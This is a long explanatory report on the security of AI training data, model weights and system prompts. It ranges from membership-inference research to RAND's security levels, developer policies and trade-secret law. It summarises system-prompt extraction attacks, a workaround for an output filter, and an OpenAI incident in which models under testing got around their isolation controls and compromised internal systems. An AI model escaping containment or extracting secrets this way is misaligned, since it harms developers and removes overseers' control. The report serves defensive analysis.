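Several early tests for whether a text was in a language model's training data scored around 0.8, where 0.5 is chance, but many of the comparisons were unfair. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training data and articles from after 2023 as the texts outside it. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a word-counting program that caught 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. It beat the best published test on that benchmark without using the model. When Wang's team drew both groups from the same shuffled data, six published tests scored between 0.487 and 0.513. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found similar flaws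 in all six datasets they checked.

Better tests of whether a text was in a model's training data beat guessing, but not by much. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models. Their tests scored below 0.7 on models of up to a billion parameters under normal training conditions. Training a model on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report that the best of 18 tests averaged 0.68 on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

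The clearest evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, then repeated part of the training of OLMo 2 1B with one randomly chosen document from each pair inserted. They compared the result with the original model, which was trained on the same data apart from the replaced text. No real investigator has such a good reference. Even so, for documents inserted once, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data detected only 3.8% of those in it. If 200 out of 100,000 documents had been in the training data, the test would flag about eight of them and about 1,000 others.

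Groups of documents are much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, the team could detect training on the whole group 80% of the time. A publisher with a large archive can therefore detect training far more reliably than a patient with one letter, but only if the publisher has similar articles that the developer certainly did not use. Physics and computing papers that the team had not inserted also became more probable because the model had trained on similar papers, and this increase was larger than the one from insertion itself. A publisher without matched articles could easily mistake that effect for proof of copying. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues more generally that, without a fair sample of unused text, nobody can work out how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer used a text.

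### Removing copies, filtering and unlearning

**Removing duplicates** from the training data reduces memorisation. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. But software that deletes identical documents will miss passages of a novel that are quoted in thousands of reviews. Developers also repeat good sources on purpose.

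**Output filters** block answers that match protected text. Google's filter interrupted some attempts to extract books from Gemini, but Ahmed and colleagues got past it by changing the settings and the request. A filter can protect only text that the developer has listed, and someone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave the filter out.

**Unlearning** is meant to make a finished model behave as if a record had never been in its training data. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the record, which takes about as much compute as the original training. Methods that need less compute adjust the existing weights to make the text less probable, but they may only hide it, as chat training hid the book text that Llama had memorized.

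Further training on other material doesn't reliably erase a text either. After another 30 billion tokens of mostly Danish training, the model Barmina and colleagues studied produced long copies of its original data only modestly less often. A third of the new training data came from the original collection, so this was not a pure test of forgetting. In Banaei's experiment, documents inserted early in a training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of it.

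It is also hard to check whether unlearning has worked. Membership tests are one way to check, but they usually miss a single document that was in the training data. A negative result after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the document is gone.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record, and any set S of models that training might produce. A training method is differentially private if

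P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The Greek letter epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller value gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If δ is zero, the formula also limits what an attacker can learn about whether the record was used:

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used the record, or odds of 1 to 1. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 1, which is a probability of 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or 73%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach only 2.7%. With ε = 2, an attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most 88%. These limits hold for every possible test, including ones nobody has invented yet.

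To do this, the training software calculates how each example would change the weights and caps the size of that change. It then adds the changes together with enough random noise to obscure any single example's contribution. The noise also obscures some of what the model should learn.

Google measured the cost with a model of one billion parameters, which it trained this way from the start with ε = 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) compares its test scores with those of two models without differential privacy:

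| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates that private training gives about the quality that ordinary training gave five years earlier. Some of the gap between its privately trained model and Gemma 3 probably comes from Gemma 3's newer design. In return, Google found no memorised text in the privately trained model when it tested about a million training samples, while every other Gemma model it checked had memorised some.

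The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one fact. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies of a short document, the combined ε could reach 14, which would let a 50% belief rise to more than 99.99%. VaultGemma may well leak far less than that, but the guarantee no longer ensures it.

### Customer data in fine-tuned models

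Fine-tuning puts a customer's records at greater risk than ordinary training does. The dataset is small, the model may go through it several times, and an attacker who has the original model can compare the fine-tuned one with it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows that such an attacker can test whether a record was in the fine-tuning data without training another model.

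Membership tests therefore work better on fine-tuned models. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on six datasets. On one of them, the test identified 19.8% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of records that weren't in the training data. Large models are also vulnerable. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports a score of 0.774 for a fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

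*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) warns that an average can also hide a few badly exposed records. A hospital should therefore test its most sensitive records individually. It can also remove names and passwords before fine-tuning, limit the number of passes through the data, and restrict the finished model to staff who are allowed to read the records. Using differential privacy during fine-tuning is another option, but it protects only the hospital's records, not text the original model had already memorised.

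### Why system prompts should hold no secrets

A model receives its system prompt and the user's message as one stream of tokens. Developers train it to give the system prompt priority, but nothing in its design separates the two, so a persuasive user can often get the model to reveal the system prompt.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that persuades models to reveal their prompts, and reports success on all 41 commercial models tested. Because the real prompts were secret, an attempt counted as successful if different approaches produced similar text. A model that repeatedly invented the same plausible prompt would also have counted as a success. Adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6%, and adding a description of common attacks reduced it by 18.4%.

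Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, avoided that uncertainty by putting a random 16-character code in the prompt and ordering each model never to disclose it. An AI agent guided by a human obtained the exact code from 296 of 363 models. One success doesn't mean a model leaks every time. The results also don't show that the other 67 are resistant, because the team had not finished with 50 and discarded 17.

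A model may reveal a secret without repeating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers told eight leading models to protect a number, then asked them about unrelated things. The researchers could work out secret numbers from the answers, and they recovered full US Social Security numbers from an agent built like a commercial product. A filter that searches answers for the secret itself would not catch this kind of leak.

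OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". Passwords and API keys belong in separate software that checks what each user may do and never passes them to the model. Rules that a business must always enforce belong there too. Serpa and colleagues list a 2023 incident in which a customer persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to accept one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe. A price check outside the model would have rejected the offer.

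## How strong is developers' security, and what would stop a state?

No AI developer can yet reliably protect its weights if one of the most capable states makes stealing them a top priority. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) judged such protection impossible at the time, and the engineers now working on it hope to make it available by 2028 or 2029. Developers can more realistically aim to stop criminals, insiders and a state's more routine operations. Outsiders know little about how close any company is to that goal, because developers publish far more about their promises than about independent inspectors' findings.

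### RAND's five levels

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 specialists for the RAND report, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the data centre. Most of these methods had already worked in real attacks on other targets. The list also includes some that experts thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts had seen but could not document publicly.

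"Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should usually stop an attacker in OC3 or below.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Two-step login, access logs, regular software updates |
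| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | OC4: leading state hacking groups, in operations they can run over 100 times a year | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
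| SL5 | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A criminal gang that bribes an engineer who works with the weights is carrying out an OC3 attack. At SL1, the company logs what the engineer opens but may let the engineer keep a copy on a laptop. At SL2, the weights stay on a few monitored servers, which hinders outsiders. But RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, and an engineer with permission to read the weights can still copy them.

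SL3 removes that permission. The engineer can run experiments on the weights only through a program that makes copying hard, and needs colleagues' approval for sensitive actions. Software monitors for unusual behaviour, and decoy files may catch an engineer looking for something to steal. If the gang gets past one layer of defence, a second should still stop it.

A state hacking group in OC4 could attack the approval software using zero-days, flaws its makers don't yet know about. SL4 therefore moves the most important protections, including the cap on outgoing data, into hardware. SL5 cuts the network's connections to the outside world, except where the company needs the weights to serve customers.

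To reach a given security level, a company needs every kind of protection that level requires, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Excellent software security won't stop thieves from carrying a backup drive out of an unguarded office.

### How good are the estimates?

The experts rated each method of attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed with it. They assumed the victim was an average technology company at SL1. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if stealing them required other methods too. If a method scored above 1 for a class of attacker, the authors placed defences against it at the security level for that class. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could postpone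 defending against them.

The ratings are informed opinion, not measurements. They combine the experts' answers into a "conceptual 'center of mass'", but most experts commented on a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but differed widely over bribery, break-ins, suppliers and what states can do. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to its weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

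Because each rating covers one operation, it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND gives other reasons to think the ratings are too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. States also reuse their tools, so each further attack costs much less than the first. The ratings mostly assume a foreign state working in secret, and a developer whose own government might send agents to its offices has a harder problem.

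### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AI has made some of RAND's 2024 ratings out of date. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the core of the Linux operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by September 2026 the company's model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

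RAND requires four independent layers at SL4 partly because states have large stocks of zero-days. If a criminal gang can get similar help from a model, a company at SL3 faces some of the attacks that RAND expected only from states. A simple formula gives an idea of the effect:

chance of getting through = (chance of passing one layer)^(number of layers)

| Independent layers | If the attacker passes each layer 20% of the time | If AI raises this to 50% |
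|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 4% | 25% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.16% | 6% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.0003% | 0.4% |

The 20% and 50% figures are invented, and real layers are never fully independent. For example, if one administrator can switch off all eight, they are effectively a single layer. But the example suggests why a company that was comfortable at SL3 in 2024 may now need some SL4 measures.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. The advantage depends on companies installing the repairs. RAND's report describes a break-in at the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a repair became available. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects attackers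 to adopt AI tools faster, because defenders have to test changes and get them approved before using them on important systems. AI also helps less with bribing a technician or getting past a guard, so those routes may become relatively more important as software security improves.

A developer's own models can also attack it. OpenAI says in its account of the Hugging Face incident that models it was testing with reduced safeguards first got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its internal research systems. RAND's five classes describe human attackers. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) indicate that the company now counts weight security among its barriers against misbehaving models as well as thieves.

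### Why the SL5 Standard starts with buildings

RAND described what SL5 would require but left much of the engineering to others. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the detailed requirements, dated March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier, which works with about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

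The draft mainly covers measures that take years to arrange. A company can change its password rules in a day, but it can't easily shield a finished building against the radio signals that computers give off. It also can't add a security feature to a chip that the manufacturer has already designed. If developers wait until a model clearly needs SL5, they won't have the buildings or chips it requires.

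The draft adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls in ten families:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management
- personnel security
- acquisition of systems and services
- supply chain risk
- protection of systems and communications
- integrity of systems and information

Together they describe a network with no outside connections, on which a company develops, trains and uses its models. The weights sit in enclaves inside it. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only approved, signed code. A physical device limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on an encrypted drive. The limit may rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues list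 this among their open questions, and suggest that sites might instead exchange drives once a day.

The buildings would follow parts of the US rules for rooms that hold classified information, with shielded walls and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. The chips would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the rest of the server or tampered with the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement, since they rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor and Nvidia doesn't claim they stop physical attacks.

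Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels. For the top two, the company would interview both the employee and people who know them. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected areas unescorted, and then only in pairs. The draft expresses uncertainty about whether any private company can vet people well enough without the government's help. It expresses the same uncertainty about outside training data, which the company would have to screen for hidden attacks even though nobody has a reliable way to detect them. It leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned models for a later version.

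A model on a network without outside connections can't serve customers, so SL5 as drafted would suit a model that a company uses only internally. The draft's main example is a developer close to automating its own AI research. To sell access to the same model, the company would have to keep another copy under weaker protection. RAND's report also called for more research before anyone could serve the public at SL5, and in her 2025 talk Thiergart treated whether inference could continue at all as an open question.

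The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, who contributed information. Their contributions don't mean that they endorse the draft or that their companies will adopt it.

### What developers promise

The three best-known American developers each call for stronger protection as models become more capable. The current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but still used the framework's thresholds to classify Astra in September.

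| Developer | What the model can do | Protection promised | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's "ASL-3" protections or better | Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
| Anthropic | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, with SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry | The same |
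| Anthropic | Automate AI research or double the pace of progress | Ambitious security research and logs of all critical development work, with SL4 as a recommendation for the industry | The same, plus at least one outside reviewer |
| Google DeepMind | Reach a critical level for misuse | "Security Level 2+" | The company |
| OpenAI | Reach a "High" level in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Security controls | An internal advisory group makes recommendations |
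| OpenAI | Reach a "Critical" level in any of these | Safeguards during development as well as after release | The same |

Anthropic's ASL-3 covers fewer attackers than RAND's similarly named SL3, which includes insiders. According to Anthropic's change log, the company narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Before that, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

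Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It now recommends SL4 for the whole industry but doesn't commit to reaching it alone. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

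For weight theft, this argument depends on whether rivals have similar models. A thief who can't steal Anthropic's model may be able to steal an equally capable one from a less careful company, so Anthropic's extra security would prevent little harm. If Anthropic's model is well ahead, the thief has no substitute. The policy allows for this case by promising that if Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

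Anthropic can still choose to pause. On 30 November it announced a delay of at least six weeks for its latest model while it strengthened safeguards against unauthorised hacking. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay in January. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, said the delay was to the model's release, but the Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), said it was to the model's training. The difference matters for theft because a finished model is worth stealing even before its release.

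Anthropic's reporting requirements have become stricter. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and disclose where it has removed text. Under a change made in April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Without such a request, the policy requires a full outside review only if a model passes the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its defences work.

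**Google DeepMind** has raised its security standard. In his essay, Nevo criticised the company for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help somebody cause mass casualties. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 version adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. RAND puts these attackers in OC3, so the new standard is meant to protect against much the same attackers as SL3. Its label, "2+", is not a level on RAND's scale and doesn't show how many of the SL3 measures the company will use. Google DeepMind also now starts assessing some risks before a model reaches a critical level.

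The 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities. Nevo complained that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. OpenAI then had to settle many of the details while developing Astra, the first model it classed as Critical.

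OpenAI's new measures include monitoring Astra whenever it works as an agent, even during training. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The same number of chips would therefore do about 83% as much work as before. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. These measures are mainly meant to control the model, but a model that can break out of its test environment might also be able to copy its own weights.

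### What outsiders can check

The most specific public estimate of developers' actual security comes from Thiergart's talk in May 2025. She guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Her estimate was based on informal dealings with the companies and is now 18 months old. Both the companies' defences and attackers' tools have improved since then, so it is not reliable as a current rating.

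An auditor would also struggle to certify a level. RAND offered its lists of measures as rough benchmarks and said explicitly that they were not a complete standard, so two companies could both claim SL3 while leaving out different measures. Several groups are trying to fix this. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a data-centre framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft released the same month, covers threats and gaps in AI data centres.

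A good standard would have to measure results as well as equipment. At SL4, RAND expects a company to try regularly to steal its own weights. If an independent team made such attempts and reported how many succeeded and how far the others got, outsiders would learn much more than they can from a list of controls. Anthropic published such a list in August, with some of its caveats redacted.

### Should developers aim for SL5?

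Cost is the most obvious objection. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he wants the government to own them. A company has reason not to pay for this itself, because it would bear only part of the harm if a foreign state misused a stolen model, and it could fall behind competitors that spent less on security. These are good arguments for public money or common rules, but they don't show that the benefits would exceed the cost.

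SL5 would also slow research. Thiergart supports SL5, but she warned that the strict compartments typical of American government programmes would reduce productivity too much for AI companies. She also said that security clearances take too long and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. RAND's experts disagreed most about this kind of measure. If the pessimists among them are right that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, developers would slow their research for very little added security. Thiergart argues that SL5 would at least make an attack much more expensive.

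Critics can also point to **open-weight models**, the best of which are only months behind the leading closed ones. If the gap is six months, stealing a released model gives a thief about a six-month lead over someone who waits for a comparable open one. Preventing that may not justify a building programme that takes years.

But the models that most need SL5 are ones that developers haven't released. If a company keeps a model for internal use for six months before selling access to it, a thief who takes it at the start gains about a year over the free alternative. The gain could be much larger if the model speeds up AI research, because the thief could use it to extend the lead. Thiergart also argues that security would still matter if China caught up, since close rivals have more reason to sabotage each other's models. Sabotage threatens a model's integrity rather than its confidentiality,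 but many of the same defences apply.

Theft is also irreversible, whereas a company can relax rules that prove too strict. This favours caution, but only within limits, because a company can't recover research time lost to strict rules either.

Nevo and the task force want to prepare the buildings, chips and procedures for SL5 in case a model turns out to need them, but they don't propose moving every model to SL5 now. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. These sites could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training. This is the most persuasive version of the case, since it costs far less than full-scale construction and doesn't slow current research.

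Its weak point is the time needed to switch. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and confirmed them on 1 September, 25 days later. Moving to SL5 would take up to six months even with everything prepared, and a spy could copy the weights from an ordinary server in the meantime. A developer would therefore have to start the move before it finished training the model, based on a forecast that might be wrong.

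## What does the law protect, and what must developers disclose?

A developer whose secrets leak despite its security can sue, and in the United States its best claim is usually under trade-secret law. That law helps companies that protect their secrets, but it doesn't require them to keep any. Some newer laws require the largest developers to guard their model weights, and others require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI is asking a federal appeals court to block one of the disclosure laws, arguing in part that it would destroy the company's trade secrets.

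### What counts as a trade secret

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law that lets owners sue, information has to meet three conditions:

1. It is secret. Other people in the field don't generally know it and can't easily find it out by proper means.
2. It has economic value because it is secret.
3. Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

The owner must also prove misappropriation, which covers acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody used improper means to get it, and disclosing or using such a secret without permission. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering (working out a secret by studying a product) or independent discovery.

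| Element | Weight file | Training dataset | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes, until someone publishes it | Not the public web pages, but perhaps the selection and the commissioned examples | Not ordinary answers, but perhaps hidden reasoning traces |
| Value from secrecy | A rival could run the model without paying to train it | A rival could skip the work of collecting and cleaning | Little for one answer, perhaps a lot for millions |
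| Reasonable measures | Access controls, encryption, staff agreements | The same, plus confidentiality terms for suppliers | Mostly terms of service |
| Likely misappropriation | A break-in or a bribed employee | Theft from a supplier, or by a departing employee | False accounts, if the answers are secret at all |

An unreleased weight file easily meets the conditions for trade secret protection. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the file secret, but those measures don't have to succeed. A jury convicted Linwei Ding even though he had got past Google's measures for months. A start-up that let every employee keep the weights on a laptop would have a weaker case. Publication ends the protection. After a leak like LLaMA's, the owner can still sue the person responsible, but it can't easily stop other people from using a file that is already widely available.

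Datasets are a harder case. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that companies can more easily claim specific details, such as a recipe, as trade secrets than general descriptions, because competitors can copy the details directly. A developer's exact rule for filtering web pages could therefore be a trade secret, but the fact that it filters them probably could not.

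Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that a model's ordinary answers don't qualify as trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them. He considers *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a website. The defendant had allegedly taken enough of the database behind the quotes to threaten the owner's business. An AI developer could make a similar argument about the copying of millions of its model's answers. Sokhansanj distinguishes the case on the grounds that it involved an existing private database and copied software code, and that distillation involves neither.

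He accepted in July 2026 that full hidden reasoning would be a different matter, but saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining it. OpenAI has since described a campaign to collect it. A developer that hides its model's reasoning and can prove that a rival tricked the model into revealing it now has a better claim than he expected. The rival would probably argue that it only asked questions, which is close to reverse engineering. According to Sokhansanj, one earlier lawsuit alleged that jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) was misappropriation, but the parties settled before the court ruled on that claim.

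The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has nearly the same three conditions and also allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. It covers only civil claims and leaves criminal penalties to the member states, whereas American prosecutors can bring federal charges.

### What other laws add

**Copyright** protects work by human authors. It covers the training code and the examples that contractors write, but it may not cover the weights, because training sets them automatically. A developer could argue that the weights are its engineers' work because they chose the data and settings, though they didn't choose the individual values. Copyright also offers little help against distillation. A distiller trains on the model's outputs without copying its code, and, as Sokhansanj notes, AI-written text is protected only if a person contributed enough to it.

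**Patents** can protect a training method, but the owner has to publish the method to get one. To enforce the patent, the owner would have to prove that a rival was using the method inside a closed model. A set of weights is not an invention in itself, and a rival that trained its own model would end up with different weights anyway.

**Contracts** fill some of these gaps by limiting what customers and employees may do with answers and files. The terms bind only people who agreed to them, not a stranger who downloads a leaked file. Enforcing them against a company in another country may also be impractical.

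**Computer-misuse law** clearly covers a hacker who breaks into a server and copies the weights, but it applies less clearly to distillation, in which a customer trains a rival model on another model's answers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for money, because he was allowed to use it. By the same reasoning, a customer who was allowed to receive the answers would not be hacking by training a model on them.

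Getting back in after the provider has closed an account is legally different. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. He therefore considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, a more promising basis for legal action than trade-secret law. A developer would have to prove who was behind the false accounts, which is difficult when the traffic comes through resellers.

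### xAI's suits against an engineer and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who had planned to join OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. She let xAI file a new complaint, which focused on Li.

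Lin dismissed that version on 15 June. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI failed to show either that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets about its Grok chatbot or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed any. Lin reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This time she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again.

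The rulings concerned misappropriation and depended on what the new employer did and knew. They did not decide whether Li took anything, which is the subject of xAI's separate suit. Employers routinely ask candidates about their previous jobs, so companies would find it risky to hire anyone from a competitor if judges treated such questions as an invitation to steal. But when an employee leaves with a developer's secrets memorized, the developer may be able to sue only that employee.

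### Bills against unauthorised distillation

Because existing law fits distillation poorly, members of Congress have proposed new measures. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a session on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess what it calls model extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

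Critics mostly accept the bill's aim but worry about its reach. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) calls it a strong starting point that needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation. He would rather make it legally safer for competing developers to share information about fraudulent accounts, because antitrust law may discourage such sharing.

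The bill had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The government could act without a new law by putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so over distillation by mid-October.

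A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that has helped open models develop. The sponsors, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, presented the bill in October. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals could stay six to 12 months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10% as much, but the evidence on distillation doesn't support such precise figures.

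Proposed Senate language published by GovInfo would define unauthorised access to AI to include both copying weights and certain kinds of systematic querying. Existing law generally does not group the two together. The effect on researchers and ordinary business customers would depend on how narrowly Congress defined the querying.

### Duties to protect weights

The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

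The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, which are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 covers. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain very little by stealing it.

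California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and alteration. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by committing to weak protections and carrying them out. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hattingh notes that both laws let developers withhold trade secrets from what they publish.

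These rules differ most after a theft. A developer that has signed the EU Code must send a first report on a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days. SB 53 allows 15 days and requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a Californian developer's unreleased model and used it quietly without killing or injuring anyone, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

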